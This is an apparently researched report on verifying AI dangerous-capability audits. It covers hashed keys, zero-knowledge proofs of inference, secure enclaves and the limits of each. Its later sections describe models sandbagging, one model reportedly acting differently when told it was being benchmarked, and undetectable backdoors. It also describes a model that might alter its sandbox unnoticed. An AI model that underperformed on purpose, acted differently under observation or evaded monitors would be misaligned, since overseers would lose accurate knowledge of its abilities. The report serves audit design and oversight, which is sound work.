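| A temperature from 0 to 300 degrees | 301 | 5 hours | 1 minute |
| A name from a list of common chemicals | 10,000 | 7 days | 10 minutes |
| A structure from a list of a billion molecules | 1,000,000,000 | 1,900 years | 1.9 years |

On average, an attacker would need only half as long. At an assumed price of 3 cents per core-hour, trying all 10,000 chemicals would cost about $5. So the scheme can't protect a multiple-choice test at all, and it protects a question with a short list of plausible answers only from people who won't rent a computer to try them. The slow hashing also delays honest developers, who need about 17 hours on one core to hash a thousand replies.

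Including the question in the hash forces an attacker to hash the 10,000 chemicals again for each question. Otherwise, they could hash the chemicals once and look up the answers to every question in every published key. Repeating the work for 500 questions would take nine and a half years on one core, instead of a week.

The experts could make guessing harder by hashing several answers as one string. Five answers with 100 candidates each have ten billion combinations, which one core would need about 19,000 years to try. But a model that got four of the five right would score nothing, so the test would understate its ability.

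### Why better models weaken the scheme

A long list of candidates gives much less protection once a language model has ranked them. If the model rarely names the right chemical on its first attempt but usually has it among its hundred best guesses, an attacker can hash those guesses in 100 minutes instead of spending up to a week on the whole list. A match also shows the attacker which guess is right, which the model couldn't do.

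According to Bricman, a model that needs so few attempts arguably already had some of the knowledge. That seems only partly reassuring, because a person without expertise can't pick the right answer out of a hundred on their own but can with the published key. The auditor also can't make a hash slower to compute after publishing it, so attackers can use 2026 models on a key designed with 2023 models in mind.

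The questions are public as well, and they may draw attention to dangerous topics. Bricman considers diluting them with less sensitive ones. But if only 10% of the questions matter, a model could score 90% while missing all of those, or 10% while getting them all right. Bricman also considers encrypting the later questions with a key made from the answers to the earlier ones. This would hide the later questions from anyone who didn't already know the subject, but a model that failed an early question could never try them.

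The more basic problem for an overseer is that the developer scores its own model. It can report a low score for a model that did well, and the overseer can't detect the lie from the hashes. Bricman speculated that zero-knowledge proofs might one day solve this.

### Proving the grade

The main parts of that solution now exist for short questions. A proof of inference can show that a committed model produced the replies, and a second proof can show that the grading was accurate.

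Slow hashing fits badly with such proofs. A minute of work on a modern processor core is more than 100 billion instructions, which SP1 would have to cut into at least 25,000 pieces for every answer. The question writers can use an ordinary commitment to the answer key instead, as long as they do the marking themselves. One way to arrange the test is this:

1. The developer commits to the weights. The writers commit to the questions and the answer key, and publish the marking rule and the pass mark.
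2. The writers send the questions to the developer, which runs the model and commits to the replies.
3. The developer proves that the committed model produced the committed replies from the committed questions.
4. The developer sends the replies privately to the writers, with the random strings that open the commitments.
5. The writers mark the replies. They then prove that these replies, marked against the committed key, fall below the pass mark or reach it.
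6. The overseer checks the proofs and learns only the verdict.

Even multiple-choice answers can't be recovered from the commitments by guessing. On the assumptions used earlier, proving the replies to a thousand short questions costs roughly $8 in GPU time. Marking a thousand multiple-choice answers takes only a very simple program.

The developer sees the questions, so the question writers can safely use them only once. The writers also see the model's replies. They learn nothing dangerous from a list of multiple-choice answers, but a page-long reply about how to make a weapon might contain something new to them, and as experts they are well placed to use it.

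Written answers also need a program to mark them, such as a language model with a list of criteria. The program's marks may be wrong even when the proof is valid.

### What a score gives away

The writers could prove the exact score instead of a verdict, which would tell the overseer more. But anyone who can repeat the test can use exact scores to recover the answer key. Bricman points out that an attacker only has to change one answer and see whether the score changes.

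On a test of 100 questions with four options each, an attacker who sees only the total score can work out the whole answer key in at most 201 attempts. Suppose answering A throughout scores 27. The attacker then changes the first answer to B. If the score rises to 28, B is right, and if it falls to 26, A was right. If it stays at 27, the answer is C or D, and one more attempt shows which. An attacker who changes many answers at once can manage with fewer attempts.

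A test of 100 questions with four options each has 4^100 possible answer keys, so the key holds 200 bits of information. An exact score has 101 possible values, so it reveals at most log₂ 101 ≈ 6.7 bits, and an attacker needs at least 31 attempts to be sure of recovering the key. A pass-or-fail verdict reveals at most one bit, which raises the minimum to 200 attempts.

A verdict usually reveals much less than one bit. With a pass mark of 50, changing one answer affects the verdict only if the attacker had 49 or 50 right, and someone guessing at random gets 50 or more about once in 15 million attempts. An attacker whose model already scores close to 50 can still learn the answers one at a time, so the overseer also has to limit the number of tests, since ten verdicts can reveal at most 10 of the 200 bits.

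A proof of inference makes such attacks harder, because the answers have to come from the committed model. But a developer could retrain the model slightly before each attempt, so the limit should apply to the developer rather than to each set of weights.

A verdict also hides how close the model came to the pass mark, which an overseer may need to know before the next model arrives. The writers could instead publish a score with random noise added. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) studies audits that use differential privacy, a way of adding noise so that a published figure depends very little on any one record. There, the noise protects people in the audit data, but it could also hide the effect of changing one answer. Repeated tests would average the noise away, so the limit on attempts would still matter.

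The noise may also change what developers do. In Burnat and Davidson's model, the auditor decides in advance how much of the permitted precision to give each measure of harm, and the developer shifts its safety work in response. A developer that knows which measures are noisiest presumably has less reason to fix the problems they cover.

### Putting both secrets in one sealed machine

With a secure enclave, the developer doesn't have to see the questions. An enclave is a hardware-protected area whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, using a key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. The developer can send in the model's weights, and the evaluator can send in the questions.

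Both sides need to know what software the enclave contains before they send it anything, and they can find out through attestation. The manufacturer burns a unique secret into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from it. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate that lets anyone verify the chip's signatures. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control, and the chip signs the hashes.

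The evaluator compares the hashes in the signed report with those of the software it expects. If someone had added a line of code that sent the questions to the developer, the hashes would differ and the evaluator would send nothing. The report also includes a number that the evaluator has just chosen, so nobody can pass off an old report as new. The evaluator encrypts the questions with a public key from the report, so that only this enclave can read them.

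A matching hash is reassuring only if someone has examined the software it belongs to. Trask and colleagues therefore want public source code that produces exactly the same file whenever anyone builds it. The chip's lowest-level software is closed-source, so users have to trust the manufacturer for that part.

Chip makers designed enclaves to protect one customer from a cloud company. When two customers distrust each other, both have to approve the program that will handle their data. Trask and colleagues give the example of two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer. Each can read a short program that compares two numbers, check that it does nothing else, and send it their bank balance.

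Testing a model is harder because the developer's program for running it may itself be a trade secret. Trask and colleagues suggest letting the developer black out the secret parts. A tool confirms that those parts call only approved functions, such as one that adds two tables of numbers. None of the approved functions can send data out of the enclave, so the hidden code can't either.

### The double-blind pilot

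Google DeepMind piloted such a test in 2026 on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its proprietary models. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced the pilot on 27 August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, and Trask and colleagues give the details in the accompanying technical report.

The questions came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry group MLCommons. No model had ever processed them. They covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, ran the test. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran another with its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

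The enclave covered an Intel processor and one Nvidia H100 GPU in Google's cloud. PySyft, open-source software from the nonprofit OpenMined, managed the exchange. The procedure goes as follows:

1. The two sides agree on a test, and one of them starts the enclave. This gives that side the power to switch it off, but no other privileges.
2. Each side asks the enclave for its signed hashes and checks them.
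3. If their programs have to fit together closely, each side can supply a mock model or mock questions for the other to practise on.
4. Each side uploads its code and its secrets through an encrypted connection.
5. Each side reviews the other's code, apart from any parts blacked out, and approves it.
6. The enclave runs the test and releases the results to whichever side they agreed on.

According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator saw the weights, and Google DeepMind saw neither the prompts nor the responses. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes an earlier trial with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. The trial tested GPT-2 on five rows of a public biology dataset, so neither side had a secret to protect.

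Trask and colleagues report that legal agreements and code review, rather than computing power, were the bottleneck in the new pilot. They hope that standard procedures will eventually remove most of that work. They published no scores, running times or number of prompts, and their figure of less than 5% for the enclave's overhead comes from a 2023 Nvidia article. The pilot shows that two organizations can agree to such a test and complete it, but the published report doesn't show how safe the model is.

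The secrecy was also weaker than in the intended design. Replacing all of Google's proprietary code would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted some code it could not inspect. Outsiders can't reproduce the enclave's operating system exactly, because building it requires private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report, which Trask and colleagues acknowledge required more trust in Google. Google owned the model and the machines too, so AVERI was relying heavily on the company it wanted to hide the questions from.

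That seems acceptable for a first trial with a general safety benchmark. But *AViD Workshop 2026* mentions private tests that might contain classified data. A government with such a test would probably want the machine outside the developer's building and an attestation service that the developer doesn't run.

AVERI's staff also decrypted the model's replies and graded them. The enclave kept the replies from Google, but if the model had written a working weapon recipe, the staff grading it would have read it.

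Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could also help contain highly advanced models during hacking tests, because the enclave would halt if a model altered its own sandbox. This may be too optimistic, because the hashes describe the software as it loads. They also warn that an administrator who could log in might change the code after the enclave had sent its signed hash. A model that gained similar access might also go unnoticed.

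### Releasing only the score

An enclave can keep the model's replies secret from everyone if a program inside it marks them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that releases only one overall result. The chip signs a statement linking this result to the hashes of the weights, the marking program and the questions, and the enclave publishes the statement in a public log. A customer who later uses the model in another enclave can get a signed statement that a reply came from the model that got that result. This serves much the same purpose as a proof of inference, but the customer relies on the chip's signature instead of a mathematical proof.

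Schnabl and colleagues tested a prototype on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. They used an Amazon enclave that had no GPU, so they had to compress the model, Llama-3.1-8B, to four bits per weight. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a GPU. The cost of 100,000 tokens rose from $0.12 to $5.80, about 48 times as much. The paper gives a figure of 21.7 times, but this matches its results for an ordinary processor without the enclave. The lack of a GPU was therefore the larger factor, and the enclave roughly doubled the cost again.

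The compressed model also got 51.4% of general-knowledge questions right, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed one. In a dangerous-capability audit, a similar drop in accuracy would make the model look safer than it is. An enclave can attest that it made the compressed version from a particular set of weights, but not that the two versions are equally capable.

Automatic marking works best for questions with fixed answers, but another language model could mark written answers. In *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*, a trusted model inside an enclave takes the auditor's place, which could spare people from reading hazardous replies. The post notes that assumptions about how hard the other side will try to exploit this model vary by use. A developer under audit has a strong motive to exploit it, and could, for example, train its own model to write dangerous answers that the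 marker would mistake for nonsense.

### What enclaves cost, and whom they leave people trusting

Enclaves that include GPUs have removed most of the computational overhead. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, report measurements by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters. On eight H200 GPUs, enclave protection slowed ordinary use by 6.7%. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company sells the service that Pour Demain used, describe a slowdown of 5 to 7% as typical.

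The overhead rose to 33.4% when the testers added a tool for reading the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing a reply. An auditor might want these because a model may have learned things that don't show up in its replies. A GPU computes at nearly full speed inside an enclave, but the machine has to encrypt the traffic between the GPU and the main processor. Normally there is little traffic to encrypt, because the software records the hundreds of instructions for a token once and replays them with a single command. The tool has to run its own code as each layer finishes, so the software can't use the recording. The processor has to send the instructions one by one, which creates more traffic to encrypt.

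Even 33% is far less than the 70 to 95 times as much GPU time that FlashProve needs. The saving comes from trusting the hardware instead of checking the mathematics. People with physical access to the machines have breached enclaves, so both sides must trust the chip makers, the company that runs the machines and everyone that company lets near them.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several makers, so that each party can rely on the maker it trusts. This makes a false result harder to pass off but puts the secrets at greater risk, because one broken enclave is enough to leak them. For hazardous knowledge, the added risk seems to outweigh the benefit, because an overseer who suspects a false score can order another test, but nobody can take back leaked questions or weights. With a proof of inference, the weights never leave the developer's computers,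 which may justify the extra computation for the most sensitive models.

### Computing on encrypted questions

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on numbers that it cannot read. In a toy example, an evaluator wants a developer to add 12 and 30 without seeing them. The evaluator hides them by adding a secret number to each, 57 to the first and 81 to the second, and keeping only the last two digits, which gives 69 and 11. The developer adds these and returns 80. The evaluator subtracts 57 and 81, which gives −58, then adds 100 to get back into the range 0 to 99, which gives 42.

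Real schemes can also multiply encrypted numbers, which is enough to run an approximate version of a language model. The evaluator encrypts the questions, the developer runs the model on them without being able to read them, and the evaluator decrypts the replies. The developer keeps the weights, and neither side has to trust a chip maker.

The main obstacle is computing time. Secure multi-party computation, which splits the data among several computers, is often faster than homomorphic encryption. Even so, PUMA, a three-computer system from 2023, took around five minutes to produce one token with a 7-billion-parameter model. At that speed, a thousand one-letter answers would take three and a half days. Newer protocols, such as the one from February 2026 described earlier, are faster. Short tests of small models therefore look feasible, but testing a frontier model that reasons for thousands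 of tokens before answering would probably take far too long.

With encryption alone, the evaluator also can't tell which model the developer ran. The developer could use a weaker one, and the evaluator would decrypt its poor answers without noticing the switch. To rule this out, the developer would also have to prove that it ran the agreed model, which takes more computation.

| Method | What stays secret | Whom or what people must trust | Cost | Kinds of question |
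|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashed answer key | The answers, if they are hard to guess; the questions are public | The developer, to report its score honestly | About a minute on one processor core per answer | Short, exact questions about obscure facts |
| Committed key with proofs of inference and grading | The weights and the key; the developer sees the questions and the writers see the replies | The mathematics and the checking software; the writers, to keep the replies to themselves | About $8 of GPU time per thousand short questions | Multiple choice, or anything else a program can mark; at most 1,024 tokens with FlashProve |
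| Secure enclave | The weights and the questions; also the replies, if a program marks them inside | The chip makers, the machines' operator and the approved software | 7 to 33% more time in one measurement on a large model | Almost any, but written answers need a human reader or a marking model |
| Encrypted computation | The questions, from the developer; the weights, from the evaluator | The developer, to run the right model; with split data, the computers' operators, not to pool their pieces | Minutes per token for a 7-billion-parameter model in 2023, less now | Short questions for small models |

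## What does a valid proof leave unproved?

Suppose a developer commits to a model's weights, and experts give the model a hidden test of 500 short-answer questions about one class of weapon. It gets 60 right, or 12%. The proofs are valid, the checking program has no bug like the one in Google's, and the running code matches the design that Lean checked. The overseer now knows how the committed model did on those questions, but not whether the developer's AI could help someone build a weapon, which is what they wanted to know.

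### What the statement contains

Leaving the marking aside, the proof establishes that the developer knows weights *W* and a random string *r* for which

Commit(*W*; *r*) = *c*, and Model(*W*, *q*ᵢ) = *a*ᵢ for every *i* from 1 to 500.

Here *c* is the published commitment, *q*ᵢ is a question and *a*ᵢ is the model's reply. Any weights that satisfy these equations allow a valid proof. The equations don't cover how the developer got the weights, what else the model can do or what other models the developer has.

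*Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows that a valid proof of inference is not evidence of how much computation the developer did. A proof about a large architecture therefore does not show that a large model did the work. An overseer who wants to know what a model can do should rely on test results and ignore its stated size.

The model a developer commits to may not be its best. Anthropic and OpenAI found cryptographic weaknesses while testing unreleased models, so both had models that no customer could use. A company in that position could commit to an older model and produce valid proofs about it for years.

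Requiring the company to prove, during deployment, that randomly chosen replies to customers came from the tested model would make it harder to have one model tested and sell another. But these proofs wouldn't reveal a model that only the company's staff use, because customers never receive its replies. No proof about *c* can show that the company has no other weights, so the overseer would have to look for them in other ways, such as by examining the company's records and use of computing power.

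### From a fixed test to new questions

Even for the committed model, the 12% score describes only those 500 questions. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a developer who knew the test data in advance could get a model certified as over 99% accurate when it was less than 30% accurate on fresh data. The certificate was valid because it covered only the test data.

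Their remedy starts with a better definition of what the developer has to prove. Let *f*(*h*, *S*) = 1 mean that model *h* passes on a particular set of questions *S*. Most earlier schemes prove only this. The auditor really wants a property *F*, where

*F*(*h*) = 1 when Pr[*f*(*h*, *S*) = 1] > *p*.

The probability is over question sets *S* drawn at random from a distribution, which gives each question a certain chance of being drawn. The auditor chooses the level *p*. A model has property *F* if it would probably pass on a new set from the same distribution.

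Luck and colleagues get from *f* to *F* with a protocol they call commit-sample-prove:

1. The developer commits to the model.
2. The auditor draws *n* questions independently from the distribution and sends them to the developer.
3. The developer proves in zero knowledge that the committed model passes on these questions.

As with zkLLMPoT, the developer commits to the model before the questions are drawn, so it cannot fit the model to them. The security proof formalises this with an extractor, like the one for three-colouring. The extractor recovers the model behind a successful proof, rewinds the developer's program to just after the commitment, supplies new questions and recovers the model again. If the two models differ, the developer has opened one commitment in two ways, which the binding property makes infeasible. If they are the same, the model has passed a test whose questions were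 drawn after it was fixed.

Adding a proof of training would not achieve the same thing, because the developer chooses the training data and can follow the stated procedure exactly while using data designed to make the model pass the test.

Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable, often because the papers allowed public test data or didn't specify when the developer would see the test. Kang's protocol for verifying accuracy required the developer to commit to a model before seeing the test. It also required both sides to put down a deposit, which the developer would lose by refusing to prove the required accuracy after seeing the test. In a dangerous-capability audit, the overseer could instead count a refusal as a failure.

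### How many questions are enough?

A random sample can still mislead, so the definition allows a margin of error, δ. Luck and colleagues work this out for error rates, but the same calculation applies to the share of dangerous questions that a model answers correctly. Suppose the overseer is satisfied with a true rate of at most *t*, and accepts the model if its rate on the test is at most *t* + δ. Then a model with a true rate of *t* or less fails with probability at most

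2e^(−2*n*δ²),

and a model with a true rate above *t* + 2δ passes with at most the same probability. With *t* = 10%, δ = 2% and 10,000 questions, this probability is below one in a thousand. Models with true rates up to 10% almost always pass, those above 14% almost always fail, and those in between could go either way. Halving the margin to 1% takes 40,000 questions.

Ten thousand questions about weapons would be hard to find. The same mathematics, Hoeffding's inequality, shows what the overseer can conclude from 500:

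Pr[observed rate ≤ true rate − ε] ≤ e^(−2*n*ε²).

Setting the right-hand side to 1% gives

ε = √(ln 100 / (2 × 500)) ≈ 0.068.

If the 500 questions were fresh, the overseer can say with 99% confidence that the true rate is below about 18.8%. If the true rate were higher, a score of 12% or less would occur in fewer than one in a hundred tests. An exact calculation for questions marked right or wrong lowers the limit to about 16%, but Hoeffding's inequality, which gives the 18.8% limit, also works when examiners give partial marks.

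| Fresh questions, 12% answered correctly | True rate is below, with 99% confidence | GPU cost of proving the replies |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27.2% | $0.80 |
| 500 | 18.8% | $4 |
| 2,000 | 15.4% | $16 |
| 10,000 | 13.5% | $80 |

The last column uses the earlier estimate of $8 per thousand short questions. Paying experts to write the questions would cost far more than the proofs.

The 99% applies to a single test. A developer might submit 20 slightly different models, all a little too capable to pass reliably. If each has a 1% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%, even if every test uses fresh questions. The overseer should therefore keep a record of failed attempts and require stronger evidence after each one.

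The confidence figure also depends on where the questions came from. Suppose experts write 5,000 questions, and the auditor picks 500 at random after the developer commits. The 18.8% limit then applies to the whole pool, but not to questions the experts never thought of, which attackers are free to use. Similarly, Tan and colleagues point out that nobody can directly certify how well a model in general does on new data, because that depends on an unknown distribution.

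A pool also helps because the developer sees the questions in each test, so the auditor can't safely reuse them. In this example, the auditor has enough questions for ten tests before the experts have to write more. Luck and colleagues also suggest hiding the questions with secure multi-party computation, or continuously auditing the model on users' requests.

A rate can also be the wrong thing to measure. A model that scores 12% may always answer the same 60 questions correctly and always miss the rest, or it may have a 12% chance of answering each question correctly on any attempt. In the second case, someone who asks the same question 20 times has a 92% chance of getting at least one correct answer. Repeated attempts are especially useful to an attacker who can check answers automatically, as with software attacks. The statement should therefore specify how many attempts the model had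 at each question.

### Why inability is harder to prove

To prove that a model can write a working attack program, the developer needs only one example:

there is a prompt *q* for which Check(Model(*W*, *q*)) = 1.

Check is a program that recognizes a working attack, and the prompt must not already contain the answer. One success is enough, provided it is too difficult to be a lucky guess. A claim of inability has a different form:

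for every prompt *q*, Check(Model(*W*, *q*)) = 0.

A model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens has about 10^510 possible prompts of 100 tokens, and the developer can try almost none of them. In theory, this claim also has an interactive proof if prompts have a limited length, but nobody knows how to produce one with a realistic amount of computing. The formula also leaves out much of what attackers can do, such as connecting the model to other software or retraining it.

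When testers fail to draw out an ability, the result shows only that their methods didn't work. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) describes a developer's result as a lower bound on a model's ability, because outsiders with better methods or more computing power may get more out of it. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about ability is a claim about a testing configuration if it leaves out the elicitation method. It cites work by METR showing that, on certain tasks for AI agents, the elicitation method made much more difference than the model version.

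The amount of text a model may produce can greatly affect its test results. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents different token budgets. Agents solved about 8% of the tasks in one set of hacking tests only after using at least 10 million tokens. AISI also estimated the longest task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that one recent model could complete with 80% reliability. The estimate rose from around 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with 50 million. No model completed a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours until it had at least 30 million tokens, which is about 29,000 times FlashProve's limit for one text. An overseer who accepted only tests that FlashProve can cover today would badly underestimate what agents can do.

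More tokens don't always raise a score. On HealthBench, a set of healthcare tasks, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. UK AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, as in programming, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent. A score that has stopped rising as the budget grows is much better evidence of inability than one low score. A developer could prove the scores at several budgets so that the overseer could see whether they had levelled off.

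The overseer can also reduce the uncertainty by having auditors do their own elicitation. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists methods ranging from carefully written prompts to access to external tools. Auditors can try many of these without seeing the weights, as long as the developer proves that the replies came from the committed model. The public statement should include the token budget, the tools and the number of attempts, so that readers don't mistake a brief test for a thorough one.

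Under stronger assumptions, testers' failure to elicit a dangerous capability can show a limit on how dangerous the model could be. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains that the testers have to stand in for the attackers and be at least as dangerous as them. For a weapons audit, the testers would need at least as much skill, time and computing power as the attackers. An overseer can judge whether they have this, but a proof about the weights provides no evidence either way.

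Even a fair judgement will go out of date as people find better prompts and computing gets cheaper. A commitment doesn't expire, so an auditor in 2028 could send new questions to a model from 2026, with a larger budget and better tools, and the developer would have to answer with the same weights. The overseer would need to make sure the developer keeps them. If the result is much worse than the original, it may be too late to recall a model whose weights are public, but a company that still controls access can add safeguards.

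### Models that do badly on purpose

More effort may not help if the model is sandbagging, or holding back, whether because its owner trained it to fail or because of something it learned in training. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) gives a simple reason why sandbagging is hard to rule out. A model that can tell two cases apart can always answer as if it couldn't, but a model that can't tell them apart has no way to answer as if it could. Tests can therefore catch a model that overstates its ability but not one that hides it. If a strong model imitates a weaker one exactly, both give the same reply to every question, so neither an examination of the replies nor a zero-knowledge proof about them can distinguish the two models.

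There are signs that current models behave differently in tests than in use. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of one task, but in only 7% when it was told in the prompt that the task was part of a benchmark. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it concerns cheating rather than dangerous knowledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, discusses an OpenAI model that reportedly performed below its ability without making this obvious.

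Auditors have struggled to detect deliberate underperformance even with full access. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, had one team prepare five models, two of which underperformed on purpose, and asked another team to identify them. The second team had 160 person-hours and could study the models' replies and internal activity. It classified only one of the five correctly, and wrongly labeled all three normal models as underperforming. When it could also train the models, it classified two correctly.

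Hidden tests probably make detection harder, because auditors who receive only a verdict can't look for suspicious replies. The proof could also disclose facts such as how many questions the model refused to answer. A score well below chance can be a clue too. If the 500 questions had been multiple choice with four options, guessing would have got about 25% right. A score of 12% would strongly suggest that the model recognized correct answers and avoided them, unless the wrong options were unusually tempting. A more careful model would aim for 25% so that it appeared to be guessing.

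Taylor and colleagues had more success removing underperformance than detecting it. Training on a single correct answer from the test brought out the full ability of every underperforming model. It sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was holding back. This limitation matters less to an overseer who mainly wants to know what the model can do. The method may also work less well on models that underperform without having been trained to, as these were.

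A developer could prove in zero knowledge that it had trained the committed model in this way before the test. At zkLoRA's speed, proving ten training steps on a 13-billion-parameter model would take a little over two hours. But the correct answer has to come from the same kind of test, because training on other tasks didn't work. In a weapons audit, somebody would have to give the developer a hazardous answer or run the training inside a secure enclave.

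*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a classifier can give it hidden behaviour that no efficient test will find. Random checks miss it because it appears only on very rare inputs. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a stronger result for a class of deep networks. Even someone with all the weights and unlimited computing power could do little better than guess whether the trainer had tampered with the network. Together, these results rule out a general method for certifying that a model has no hidden behaviour, though neither shows that today's language models contain any.

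It may still be possible to remove hidden behaviour without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, 2024) describes techniques that provably do this for certain kinds of model, without access to the weights. Tan and colleagues measured how models respond to small changes in their weights, and this revealed models with planted behaviour that ordinary accuracy tests had missed. A developer can prove the result of that measurement in zero knowledge, but the result is meaningful only if the developer has committed to the real training data.

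Checks during use could catch some of what the tests miss. Luck and colleagues describe OATH, a 2024 system for auditing fairness. The auditor receives commitments to customers' requests and the model's replies, and the company can later prove facts about them without revealing the conversations. An overseer could use a similar system to learn what share of real replies a specified program would classify as dangerous, and compare it with the share in the original test. The result would depend on how good the program was. It would also cover only requests made through the company's service, so it would not show what someone could do with stolen weights.

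## Could a regulator rely on such proofs in a dangerous-capability audit?

A regulator would probably use these tools for only part of an audit. Governments already check dangerous capabilities by getting access to the models and having people they trust read the outputs.

### What governments do now

In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models for national-security risks before release. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), President Biden called on the Energy Department and other agencies that October to run AI safety tests in classified settings. In those settings, cleared staff can compare a model's answers with secret documents, which most of a company's own testers could not do.

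Government testers can get extensive access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving US and British testers versions of its models that ranged from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded, including "helpful-only" models, which don't refuse dangerous requests. The testers also got details of known vulnerabilities, examples of prohibited requests and scores from the classifiers that flag dangerous conversations. This helped them target their search for weaknesses, but it also gave them a lot of hazardous material.

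Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, kept more secret when they built a classifier that separates harmless conversations about nuclear topics from worrying ones. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains that the agency had to protect classified information and the company had to protect its users' conversations. The agency supplied example prompts, from which Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial test cases.

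According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, the classifier was based on the agency's list of risk indicators, and the agency checked the classifier's judgements. It was 96% accurate, which would mean about a dozen mistakes on 300 prompts. Anthropic now runs the classifier on conversations with Claude, according to *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*.

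The project needed no cryptography, because the agency could choose indicators it was willing to share. But the most revealing signs of weapons development may be ones the agency would never share, and outsiders can't tell whether it left any out. The project also tested a filter, which is easier than testing what the model itself knows.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to request documents from providers of general-purpose models, obtain access to the models for evaluation, and order the companies to reduce risks, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or if a company's documents don't settle whether it has complied. It may appoint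 independent experts to do this, and their access can extend to source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

Zero-knowledge proofs could be useful before the Commission evaluates a model itself. If a company's documents included proofs that a committed model had produced the reported scores, the Commission might need to do fewer of these evaluations. But the Commission decides whether the documents are sufficient, so a company probably couldn't insist on providing a proof instead of access to the model.

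The companies may also set up their own testing body. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing one in September. Its staff would test unreleased models from competing companies, so each company would have a strong reason to hide its weights from the staff.

### A biological-risk audit from start to finish

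Suppose a regulator wants to check a developer's claim that its model would give little help to someone making a biological weapon. The test has 500 short factual questions and 20 planning tasks that each need an answer several pages long. In an ordinary audit, eight specialists write the test, and three of them grade the planning tasks. Four testers try to elicit the model's best performance. Six of the developer's staff run the test and can see the questions and replies. Twelve officials, lawyers and outside reviewers then read the evidence. With these invented numbers, 30 people see hazardous material.

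The specialists who write the test have to know the answers, so no tool can hide the test from them. They can commit to the questions and the marking guide. The regulator receives this commitment, along with the number of questions and a broad description of the subject.

The developer first fixes the model by committing to its weights before it can learn anything about the questions. Nobody needs to see hazardous material at this stage, but the regulator has to decide which versions the developer must commit to. Testers may want a helpful-only version, while the public gets one that refuses. If the only difference is a filter outside the weights, one commitment covers both. If the developer retrained the model to stop it refusing, the regulator needs either a separate test of the released version or a proof of that retraining, which would be slow for a large model.

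To elicit the model's full capability, the testers try different prompts, tools and token budgets until the scores stop rising. They have to read some of the replies, because a low score may come from a refusal, a formatting mistake or real ignorance, and each has to be handled differently. They could do much of this work on harmless laboratory tasks, but someone still has to confirm that the same methods work on dangerous ones. An enclave can hide the weights from the testers, but no tool lets them do their job without reading replies. They report their methods and the score at each budget.

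A secure enclave fits best for running the test. With a proof of inference, the developer would see the questions, and the planning tasks are too long for FlashProve. The enclave hides the questions from the six developer staff who would otherwise read them, and the regulator receives the chip's signed report on the software and weights.

The specialists could also mix 50 harmless questions into the test and later ask the developer to prove how the committed model answers them. If someone had tampered with the enclave to run a weaker model, some of the proven answers would probably differ from the answers given in the test. This check would fail if the tampered software switched models only for dangerous questions, but it would catch a simple substitution without anyone having to trust the chip maker.

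A program inside the enclave marks the short answers. Three specialists mark the plans, because no program can reliably determine whether a biological procedure would work. They sign their marks, and a zero-knowledge proof can show that the marks add up to the reported result. The regulator should also learn how far the graders disagreed, since a single verdict would have hidden the disagreement among the chemists who assessed Mythos 5.1.

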